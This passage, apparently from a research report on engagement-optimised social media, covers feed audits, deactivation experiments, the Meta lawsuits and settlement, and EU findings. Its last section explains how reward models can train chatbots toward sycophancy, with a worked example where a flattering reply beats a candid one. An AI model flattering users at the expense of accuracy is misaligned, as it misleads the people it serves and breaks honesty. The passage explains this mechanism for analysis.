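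Pecher and colleagues found a clearer pattern across subjects. They trained eight accounts on each of four topics, then had them watch and like both that topic and cooking videos for up to an hour a day. Over 15 days, each group of eight received these totals:

| Topic | On-topic videos recommended |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat Earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

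Cooking videos came to dominate the first three feeds, while politics still made up most of the fourth. Popularity alone doesn't explain this well, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics were used a similar number of times. TikTok may be limiting subjects prone to misinformation. If so, its recommender doesn't simply respond to every interest a user shows.

*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) found that YouTube's short-video feed almost immediately moved sock-puppet accounts from videos about the South China Sea or Taiwan's election to entertainment and other non-political videos. A feed that replaces politics with entertainment may still be maximising viewing time, so the absence of a political rabbit hole is weak evidence about compulsive use.

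Audits of how much harmful content young users are shown have produced very different figures. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), hate speech made up about 5% of what 13-year-olds' accounts were shown on Instagram, and mild "sensitive and mature" material made up about 3% of what they were shown on TikTok during passive scrolling. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) classed 48.6% of the videos shown to accounts of 19-year-olds in Italy as harmful. Agreement between the study's software and human raters was only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so comparisons within the study are more informative than its totals. Searching for harmful subjects usually returned 1.5 to 7.5 times as much harmful content as scrolling did, but the increase was temporary.

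### What creators make

A recommender can choose only from what people upload, so a metric may also change feeds by changing what creators produce. A Polish party told Facebook that its own posts had become more negative after the 2018 ranking change, which is unusually direct evidence that creators adapt. But the party had a motive to blame Facebook, and a hard-fought election could also have made its posts more negative.

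Creators have incentives to adapt. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (Biswas, Sabet and Lin, 2025) found that, among 51,680 political videos, toxic and partisan ones consistently drew more engagement. But a video can collect more likes because viewers respond to it more or because the platform shows it to more people. In the TikTok election audit, videos attacking a party had more views and likes than videos supporting one, but similar engagement per view. If that holds more widely, creators who attack a party get more engagement mostly because more people see their videos.

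Even if researchers measured a change in tone across a whole platform, that wouldn't prove that any creator had adapted. If ten creators post equally often, and two only attack people while the other eight never do, attacks make up 20% of posts. If three of the eight then quit because nobody sees their work, the share rises to 29% without anyone changing their style. To separate adaptation from departures, researchers need to follow the same creators before and after a change in rewards and compare them with creators the change didn't affect. The same test would work for topic and for video length, which creators had a reason to increase when YouTube moved to watch time.

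Recommendations are also only part of what rewards creators. Haroon and colleagues note that YouTube encourages problematic channels by letting them earn money, and such channels can also sell merchandise or ask for donations. A channel that gets half its views from links elsewhere could survive a large cut in recommendations.

### From exposure to harm

Audits and viewing records don't show how a video affected the person who watched it. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai, surveyed teenagers. Most said they had come across harmful videos, but many reported no discomfort. The videos may not have harmed them, or they may have grown used to seeing such videos. A feed can also change without detectably changing users' attitudes, as in the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook.

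People who see the most extreme material may already have held extreme views. Chen and colleagues had survey answers from 2018 for most of their participants, two years before they recorded any viewing. They estimated that an otherwise typical person with the lowest score for hostility to women would watch 0.4 minutes of alternative channels a week in 2020, compared with 383 minutes for someone with the highest score. Because the survey measured hostility first, the videos watched in 2020 are less likely to have caused it, though the data can't rule out that some of these viewers picked up their views on YouTube before 2018.

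## Effects on users: deactivation experiments, natural experiments and surveys

To judge how a service affects people, researchers need to know how the same people would have felt without it. If they choose at random who leaves, a deactivation study gives strong evidence of the effects of the service as a whole. It can't show which features mattered, because someone who leaves Facebook, for example, loses the ranked feed along with local groups, birthday reminders and photographs of friends' children.

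### Paying people to leave

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates that deactivation raised their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, or about four percentile places for an average person. After the payments ended, they kept using Facebook much less than before.

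*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger version, run with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, compared with 1,637 people for the earlier estimate. Participants were adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% were offered $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest were offered $25 to stay off it for only the first week. Because both groups deactivated at first, the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks.

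| Effect of five extra weeks away | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional state (SD) | +0.060 | +0.041 |
| New position of someone at the 50th percentile | 52.4th | 51.6th |
| Time on the deactivated app (minutes a day) | −37 | −20 |
| Time on all phone apps (minutes a day) | −9 | No clear change |

Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change is equivalent to about one person in 26 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so leaving Facebook produced about 22% of that improvement and leaving Instagram 15%. The Instagram result is also less certain, because it no longer met the study's own significance threshold once the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes.

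Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram (0.111 SD), while on Facebook people over 35 gained more than younger people. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the results are only suggestive. Heavy users did not gain clearly more than light users on either platform, even though they gave up the most use. This is some evidence against the view that the harm comes mainly from the amount of use.

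Participants' switching to other apps limits what the experiment can show about engagement ranking. As the table's last two rows show, people who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other phone apps, and people who left Facebook moved about three-quarters of it. TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter each gained a little. The experiment therefore compared one engagement-ranked service mostly with a mixture of others. If every ranked feed did equal harm per minute, the study would find no effect from leaving Instagram, however harmful all of them were.

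Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and they may differ from other users in ways that weighting can't correct. The election doesn't seem to explain the result, since politically active people didn't clearly benefit more than others. Seven earlier trials lasting at least a week gave estimates from 0.02 to 0.47 SD, with a weighted average of 0.11. The highest came from a one-week break by 140 people, and samples that small often produce extreme results by chance.

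### Why Meta stopped its own study

Meta did not pay the outside academics who worked with it on the 2020 election study, and they had the final say over what they published. Meta had full control of Project Mercury, a 2020 deactivation study that it ran with the survey firm Nielsen and ended early. According to court filings described by The Jakarta Post, people who left Facebook reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and Meta internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. Staff told Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. One employee compared keeping quiet about them to tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes.

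Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Morris reports in *Allegations against Meta* that Andy Stone, the company's communications director, said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects". According to Stone, people who already believed that Facebook was bad for them felt better when they left, which shows nothing about the actual effect of using it.

Participants in a deactivation study know they have left Facebook, so their expectations may affect how they report feeling. This is a serious problem for every such study, because researchers cannot use a placebo as they would in a drug trial. The 2020 election study reduced the problem by asking the comparison group to leave for a week, but participants still knew how long they had been away. Researchers can also record people's expectations beforehand and check whether only those who expected to benefit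 feel better. The problem is a good reason to run better studies, and Meta helped run one in 2020 that also found a small benefit.

Later documents make Meta's motives look worse. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that the company set an internal goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to declining mental health, and rebuffed staff who wanted to study its effects on teenagers. The documents are evidence of how Meta treated research, but they don't establish whether Haidt is right.

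### Time people would rather not have spent

People can spend an hour longer on an app than they meant to without feeling noticeably unhappier. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) set out to measure this overuse in *Digital Addiction*. They use "addiction" in the economists' sense of habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want more of it later, and a self-control problem means that they use more today than they would have chosen in advance.

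DSM-5, the main American diagnostic manual, has no entry for social media addiction. It does list gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, marked by persistent gambling despite harm.

In 2020 about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from that time over three weeks. This group used the six services 56 minutes a day less than the unpaid participants, a drop of 39%. The group still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that, which is evidence that using the services is habit-forming.

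A separate random draw gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits, which in most cases they could not immediately override. Without being paid to use it, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, though people with no self-control problem would have little reason to restrict themselves.

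The paper's best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, comes from a model built on these results. The researchers assume that the limits removed all self-control problems, an assumption they consider cautious because the limits may have removed only some. On this assumption, self-control problems account for 22 minutes of use a day before any effect of habit. Habit raises the figure because people who use an app less this month want it less next month.

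The bonus shows roughly how much. If its effect had continued to shrink at the rate it did between the last two periods, the cuts would add up to:

56 + 19 + 12 + 7.6 + … ≈ 108

This total is 1.9 times the initial cut of 56 minutes. At that ratio, someone who permanently overcame their self-control problem would make the 22-minute cut in every period, and the after-effects would build up until they used the apps about 42 minutes a day less. The paper's full model, which handles habit and people's expectations more carefully, gives a reduction of 48 minutes, or 31% of daily use.

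The 16% was therefore measured, while the 31% is a projection. The projection calls for caution because, if after-effects accumulate, the limits should have saved more time as the weeks passed, but the saving shrank slightly over the 12 weeks. Allcott and colleagues say the decline is consistent with some loss of motivation, which could have hidden a growing effect of habit. They also judge what is good for people by what those people choose in advance. But someone who plans to spend ten minutes and ends up in a long exchange with an old friend may be glad to have stayed longer.

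Overuse also varied widely between participants. By the model's estimate, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Most participants predicted their future use fairly well, underestimating it by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, although the surveys had just reminded them of their past use. Such accurate predictions suggest that many of them were no worse off on average for having the apps, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

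Monetary estimates also suggest that people can lose from overusing a platform and still gain from having it. In a 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues value the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. In the experiment, well-being rose by 0.09 SD in the group paid to cut back, mostly because people could concentrate better and were less distracted. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not clearly change.

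None of this evidence isolates the effect of a single design feature. The six services included web browsers, which people also use for work and shopping, and the experiment predates much of the growth in short video. Total minutes also can't capture the brief's distinction between a feature that people would choose to keep if asked in advance and one they would rather be without. Autoplay could be either, depending on the user, and would add time in both cases.

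### Wishing everyone would leave

Those valuations assume that everyone else stays on the platforms. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that dropped this assumption. More than 1,000 American college students made choices, with real money at stake, about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The average answers among each platform's users were as follows.

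| What the student was valuing | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping their own account while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Keeping their own account when researchers ask other participants to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Keeping the platform on campus at all | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative figures mean that users would, on average, pay for everyone to leave the platform, themselves included. The gap between the top and bottom rows is $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. This is how much worse off the average user would be as the only person without the platform than on a campus where nobody had it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users stayed on a platform they wanted gone.

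In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a draft of the underlying research paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) explain how they checked these answers. They would switch off accounts across a campus only if they recruited two-thirds of its students, and participants put the chance of this happening for Instagram at about 45%. Participants who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. When the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, people wanted to keep them, so the students were not simply expressing a dislike of phones or technology companies.

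The sample was self-selected, since only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study. It is also hard to reconcile the finding that 60% of TikTok users would pay for a month-long, campus-wide break with the finding that only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without the app. A temporary break may appeal to people who would miss TikTok if it disappeared for good.

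This kind of trap can arise without weak self-control or engagement ranking, so even a plain messaging app could create one. But it undermines the defence that people return to what they value, because a student who stays only to avoid being left out looks the same in retention figures as a satisfied user. Companies also have an incentive to make non-users worse off. The paper's example is the green bubble that marks messages from people without an iPhone.

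### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Facebook's early growth allowed a test of what happens when a whole community joins a platform, rather than when one person leaves and their friends stay. Facebook opened to American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that already had access with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Because Facebook did not choose the order of colleges at random, the comparison relies on the assumption that mental health would have followed similar trends in both groups without Facebook.

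One study found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, according to Allcott and colleagues. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. The effect is around 40% larger than the improvement another study found from leaving Facebook in 2020. Such a gap would be expected if part of the harm falls on a group and one person can't escape it by leaving, but the two studies also differ in the users' ages, the measures of mental health and the product.

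The most important difference is that Facebook had no news feed in that period, so a ranking algorithm choosing posts can't have caused the harm to those students. Comparison with other people's photographs and social lives is one possible explanation. Engagement ranking could have made such comparisons more frequent later, but the college study can't show whether it did.

### Teenagers and the limits of surveys

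The participants in the experiments above were adults, although much of the public argument is about teenagers. Haidt argues that social media is a major cause of the rise in depression and anxiety among teenage girls since the early 2010s. He bases this on the timing of that rise, surveys in which heavy users report worse mental health, and experiments in which people feel better after cutting back. He also argues that a girl who stays off social media still suffers if it has replaced the ways her friends used to spend time together.

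Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in 2024, answers that researchers looking for large effects have mostly found small or mixed associations, and that unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more. Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, has also reported very small associations in large surveys. He and Netta Weinstein found that English teenagers who used screens moderately reported better well-being than those who used them very little or a great deal. This might mean that moderate use is good for teenagers, or only that teenagers with busy social lives use screens moderately.

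Allcott and colleagues tested survey methods against their own experiment. Using the same participants' data, they estimated the effects of Facebook and Instagram by the usual methods, comparing heavier users with lighter ones and following the same people over time. The estimates differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. This weakens Haidt's argument from correlations and, equally, the reply that a small correlation must mean a small effect.

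An average can also hide serious harm to a minority. If social media lowered the well-being of 5% of teenagers by one standard deviation and left the rest unaffected, the average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations, about the size of the effects in the 2020 election study. The same average can also hide benefits to isolated teenagers who find friends online.

Psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. Leaving Instagram for five weeks during an election improved the emotional state of people that age by about 17% of that amount. A break like this, while everyone else stays on the app, is very different from a whole generation growing up with it, and the researchers point out that the result doesn't show Instagram caused 17% of the rise in distress.

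Survey estimates of problematic use vary widely with the threshold researchers choose. In the self-control experiment, 84% of the adults often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a sign of moderate addiction, such as using the phone longer than intended, and 41% had at least one classed as a sign of severe addiction, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down. Only 19% thought their phone made their life worse. Companies' definitions are also open to doubt. In July 2026 a former Facebook safety executive testified that Meta's definition of problematic use was deficient and lacked data, according to Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*.

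New laws may eventually provide better evidence about minors. By May 2026, at least 37 American states had restricted phones in schools. Allcott and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 and 2026 as evidence that such rules can improve students' well-being, their academic results or both. The rules block games and messages as well as feeds, and only for part of the day, so their effects provide little evidence about social media in particular.

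Australia has gone further by barring under-16s from major platforms, under a law passed in 2024 that took effect in December 2025. Because the law covers whole groups of friends, it could test Haidt's argument about groups, which individual deactivation can't. But it covers every under-16 in the country at once, so researchers have no random comparison group and will have to use slightly older teenagers or other countries. Some children will evade the age checks, and others will switch to other apps. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and Jiménez-Durán found that people valued alternative social apps much more when facing a collective TikTok ban than when they alone had to give it up. They also found that friends who cut back on TikTok and Instagram together spent more time on other social apps than participants in earlier individual experiments had. A ban on some platforms might therefore help less than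 the deactivation studies suggest.

Even a clear improvement among Australian teenagers would only show the effect of removing the platforms altogether. New York's SAFE for Kids Act is closer to a test of ranking, because it lets under-18s keep their accounts but prohibits algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. Only a few experiments have changed one part of a service, either by hiding like counts on Instagram or by re-ranking adults' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Neither kind found a clear change in how people felt, though both could have missed a small one.

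## Verdicts, settlements and regulators' findings on design

Courts and regulators reach conclusions about harm without waiting for an experiment on each feature. A civil jury decides whether a company's conduct harmed the person suing, and usually only has to find this more likely than not. Jurors hear sworn testimony and see internal documents that researchers rarely get, but they can't observe how that person would have fared without the apps. A verdict is therefore better evidence of what a company knew and did than of how much a feature harms users in general.

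### One young woman's case

Kaley, who appears in court papers as K.G.M., began watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine. She told a Los Angeles jury that the apps had hooked her and made her depression worse. Her case was a bellwether, a trial that helps lawyers judge what similar claims are worth. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the companies, counted thousands of similar cases pending.

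Her lawyers blamed features of the apps' design, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, because Section 230, a 1996 American law, generally protects websites from liability for what users post. The judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the posts and videos themselves.

Design and content are harder to separate in a feed. Endless scroll hooks people only through the content that ranking software supplies. But design can still have an effect of its own. In Facebook's 2017 comparison of people with and without autoplay, autoplay raised the total time spent by some users.

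The companies' lawyers mainly argued that Kaley's troubles came from a difficult home life and other problems, not from the apps. California law made it harder for this argument to succeed, because a plaintiff has to show only that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a trivial one. Jurors could find the companies liable even if they believed that her family life explained most of her distress.

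On March 25, 2026, the jury found both companies negligent and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, both split in the same proportions, so Meta's share was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. The percentages reflect the jurors' view of who was to blame, and nobody measured how much of Kaley's depression came from each app.

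The punitive damages are better evidence of the companies' priorities than the compensation is. In California, jurors can award punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which can include knowingly disregarding other people's safety. This standard of proof is higher than the one for causation.

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta took in $4.2 million about every nine minutes. The danger to the companies was that many similar awards could follow, since 2,000 of them would total $12 billion.

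Both companies asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside or order a new trial (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). The judge refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta and then YouTube appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Appeal judges mostly review questions of law, so they could decide that Section 230 barred the claims and throw out the verdict without considering whether Instagram harmed anyone.

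### New Mexico's case

A jury in New Mexico had found the day before that Meta broke consumer protection law, and imposed $375 million in penalties. The state mainly accused Meta of misleading residents about how safe its apps were for children, but also of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. The verdict supports the claim that Meta's public statements differed from what it knew. It is weaker evidence about engagement ranking, because a different feed formula would do little to stop an adult from messaging a child.

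By August, New Mexico had won a judgment of nearly $1 billion, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Swift (2026) reported in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that the state's court order lacked some of the enforcement tools that other states later negotiated with Meta. New Mexico has also won a $25 billion judgment against the company in a separate data privacy case, which has no direct bearing on addictive design.

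### What Meta agreed to change

Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, accusing it of designing features that drove compulsive use by children and of lying about the risks. Meta settled on August 26, after jurors had heard from two whistleblowers and the states' psychology expert, the Daily Journal reported. A judge approved the settlement the same day, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026).

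Bansal and Hendrix (2026) note in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Such a settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true, since a company may pay to avoid a small chance of a ruinous verdict. Its terms are more informative because they show which features the states thought worth restricting and what Meta was prepared to give up.

The deal was a consent judgment, an agreement that a court can enforce as its own order. Meta (2026) and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) list its main terms for users under 18.

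| Feature | What Meta must provide | If nobody changes a setting |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined, which only a parent can lift | The limit applies |
| Overnight block | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it | The block applies |
| Notifications | Muted from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. in the school year and from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | They stay muted |
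| Pauses | A prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at daily totals of 60 and 90 minutes | The prompts appear |
| Like counts | Hidden on teenagers' own posts and other people's | They stay hidden |
| Feed | A choice of a feed without personalised recommendations | The personalised feed continues |
| Autoplay | A choice to turn it off | Autoplay continues |

Direct messages are exempt from the daily limit and the overnight block. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* notes that a supervising parent can switch like counts back on, although California calls the rule on them a ban. Meta must also block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, better detect users who lie about their age, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

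Most of these terms change features, and none of the published ones changes the ranking objective, such as the weights that Instagram's software gives to predicted watch time, comments or shares. The feed option comes closest, since a teenager who chooses it no longer gets personalised ranking, but Meta can optimise everyone else's feed as before.

The last column of the table probably matters more than the middle one, because few people change a default, as Instagram's earlier setting for like counts showed. The two terms closest to engagement-optimised design, the non-personalised feed and the autoplay control, are also the easiest to ignore, because someone has to choose them. Take-up may still be higher than it was for like counts, since Meta must remind teenagers about the feed and parents can require either setting.

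The two-hour daily limit is much firmer than TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which barely reduced teenagers' use. A teenager who spends two and a half hours a day on Meta's apps will lose half an hour unless a parent intervenes. But the limit does not affect anyone who would have stopped before two hours, and Meta expected in a 2022 planning document that the average Instagram user would spend 46 minutes a day on the app in 2026. The limit therefore affects the heaviest users, and Meta has the same reasons as before to make its apps hard to stop using within the first two hours.

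The 15-minute prompts could help people who scroll out of habit, but such features need testing, because sleep reminders on a Chinese video app increased late-night use.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Swift reported that Meta whistleblowers and others saw the auditor as a key part of the deal. An auditor can confirm that the overnight block works, but finding out whether teenagers sleep more would require a different kind of study. Meta will also share data with a new research foundation, but only from users who consent, who may differ from those who refuse.

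The judgment also bars Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. This term bears more directly on the gap between stated and measured aims than any of the design terms, because a state could take Meta back to court if Meta's internal data contradicted its claims.

### Why the totals differ

News reports valued the deal at $12 billion, $17 billion or $18 billion, depending on what they counted. *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026) gives $12.1 billion as the guaranteed amount and $17.1 billion as the maximum. Meta's figure is about $18 billion because it includes Texas, which negotiated its own settlement. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also reaches about $18 billion by combining the two settlements.

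| | Without Texas | With Texas, by Meta's count |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | $12.1 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Depends on YouTube and TikTok | $5.0 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Maximum | $17.1 billion | About $18 billion |

Meta counts 52 attorneys general and California counts 51 because only Meta's count includes Texas. California's count covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida did not join the settlement and is still suing.

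Meta will pay in annual instalments over ten years. The guaranteed $12.7 billion averages $1.27 billion a year, less than two days of Meta's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Meta expected to record a cost of about $10 billion at once. That figure is probably lower than the guaranteed total because money due years from now is worth less today. Ten equal payments discounted at around 5% a year would be worth roughly $10 billion.

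### The terms that depend on rivals

Meta will release half of the last $5.3 billion only if YouTube also adopts a one-hour daily limit, an overnight block and age checks, and pays $5.3 billion itself. The other half depends on TikTok doing the same. If both joined, the states would collect $15.9 billion more in total. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, described this as a company paying officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors, and found no precedent for it.

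Meta's own restrictions would become stricter too. The overnight block would grow from six hours to nine, from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and Meta would have to keep both the block and the daily limit for ten years instead of five. The daily limit would fall to one hour per app. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose an hour, but one who splits two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook could still do so.

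Meta's reason for the condition is that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". The 2020 deactivation experiment on Instagram supports this, at least for adults. If a teenager spends 150 minutes a day on Instagram and 90 on TikTok, a two-hour limit on Instagram alone might move 30 minutes to TikTok and leave the total at four hours. A one-hour limit on each would cut the total to two hours, unless the teenager found a third app.

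Competition can therefore keep a company from restricting use even if its managers want to. The first company to act loses users' time to its rivals and may not help teenagers much. AEI points out that Meta would be at less of a competitive disadvantage if YouTube and TikTok also adopted restrictions. On this view, a shared rule is the best remedy, because each company could accept a loss of users' time that it would resist alone.

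The matching payments are harder to justify as protection for teenagers. A one-hour limit on TikTok might help a teenager sleep, but a $5.3 billion payment by TikTok would mainly ensure that Meta was not the only company paying. The states also had an interest in the extra money, so the clause reflects their priorities as well as Meta's. Both sides treated teenagers' time as something the companies compete for, a point missing from executives' testimony that teenagers bring in little advertising revenue.

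*Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice* (Bell, 2026) described the pressure on Meta's competitors, and an expert told Scientific American that YouTube and TikTok had "every incentive to join in" Meta's settlement rather than face lawsuits from the states. TikTok instead settled with Alabama a month later, for $116.2 million and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. Keller found that some of the wording matched Meta's agreement but that TikTok's product commitments were much weaker. Rivals can thus respond to a strict settlement by seeking a looser one. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* reported the start of another case over addictive features in October.

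### The European Commission's preliminary findings

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design creates. A company can break the law by doing either badly, and regulators don't have to prove that its app injured a particular person. After an investigation, the European Commission sets out its case in preliminary findings. The company can then examine the evidence, reply and offer changes. Only a final decision can bring a fine, of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and the company can challenge that decision in court.

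In February 2026 the European Commission made preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. It concluded that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spent on the app at night. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, which is consistent with the company's own test of its 60-minute prompt. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them.

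The Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Facebook and Instagram in July (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported that Meta would have to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion, about 6% of its 2025 revenue. Moon's (2026) headline, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*, overstates how settled the matter was. Neither case appears to have reached a final decision by early December.

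These demands would change the product more than the American settlement does. Meta's deal with the states doesn't restrict infinite scroll and makes turning off autoplay optional, while the Commission objects to both features. The Commission also told TikTok to adapt its recommender, which gives a regulator a way to influence the ranking objective. But "adapt" could mean anything from adding a survey score to removing watch time from the formula, and the effect on users would depend heavily on which change TikTok chose.

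### Is a feed's design a form of speech?

American law adds another obstacle, the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over what people publish and has no close European equivalent. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts under its own content standards as a kind of editing that the amendment protects. A jury that punishes a company for its feed may therefore be punishing it for editing. Newspaper editors also arrange front pages to hold readers' attention, and nobody can sue them for that.

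Time limits raise a related problem, because a teenager who has used up two hours can't see any more posts, whether they are dance videos or election news. Meta agreed to the limits, so no court had to decide whether a state could have imposed them. Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning that officials pressure a company to restrict speech that they couldn't restrict directly. Keller adds that users, including children, had no real opportunity to challenge the terms. This objection matters even if the limits turn out to benefit teenagers.

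The usual answer is that autoplay, notifications and endless scrolling work the same way whatever the posts are about, so a rule against them doesn't favour any opinion. In *Moody* the Supreme Court also left open whether the First Amendment protects algorithms that respond solely to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. Judges in the District of Columbia's case against Meta and New York's case against TikTok relied on that open question when they let claims about design proceed.

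California's SB 976, which restricts addictive feeds for minors, has tested the argument more directly. EPIC (2026) reported that an order in August seriously weakened the companies' claim that such features are protected speech. EPIC had supported California in the case, so its account may overstate how decisive the ruling was. In *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, the law firm Crowell & Moring argues that a decision in the same dispute has made design harder to distinguish from speech.

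The companies' two main defences are also in tension. Under Section 230 they benefit from describing a feed as other people's content that they merely pass on, but under the First Amendment they benefit from describing it as their own expression. If a company says its software only gives users what their behaviour shows they want, it strengthens the first defence and weakens the second.

Real ranking formulas make that choice difficult for judges. YouTube responds to users' behaviour by predicting clicks and watch time, but it also applies a content standard by promoting news that human evaluators consider authoritative. Its software combines the two before ordering the videos. A rule against using watch time to rank children's videos might survive a First Amendment challenge more easily than a rule about which news sources YouTube may promote, even though both would change the same formula.

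## Chatbots: user approval and return visits as training targets

A chatbot writes each reply for the person reading it, whereas a feed can only show posts that somebody has already made. A chatbot can, for example, write praise for one particular reader's business plan in seconds. When a company rewards a chatbot for holding attention, training directly changes what the chatbot writes, without creators having to adapt.

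### How approval gets into the training

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which learns to predict text by training on a vast amount of it. Engineers then train the model on examples of good replies, and after that they use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, other software scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. People can't score millions of replies by hand, so companies often train a reward model to predict the score. Engineers can train it on paid raters' judgements, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, or whether users kept talking.

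Companies usually combine several signals, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how ChatGPT behaves. With two signals, the arithmetic looks like a feed's:

reward = (weight on quality × quality score) + (weight on approval × predicted approval)

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a weak business plan, and a candid reply gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval 0.5, the candid reply scores higher, 1.05 to 0.95. If both weights are 1, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.4 to 1.3. The flattering reply shows sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

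Approval can also affect which version ships. Companies run A/B tests on chatbots much as they do on feeds, so a company that trained five versions for quality alone could still release the most flattering one if it brought the most people back.

### Replies that keep people talking

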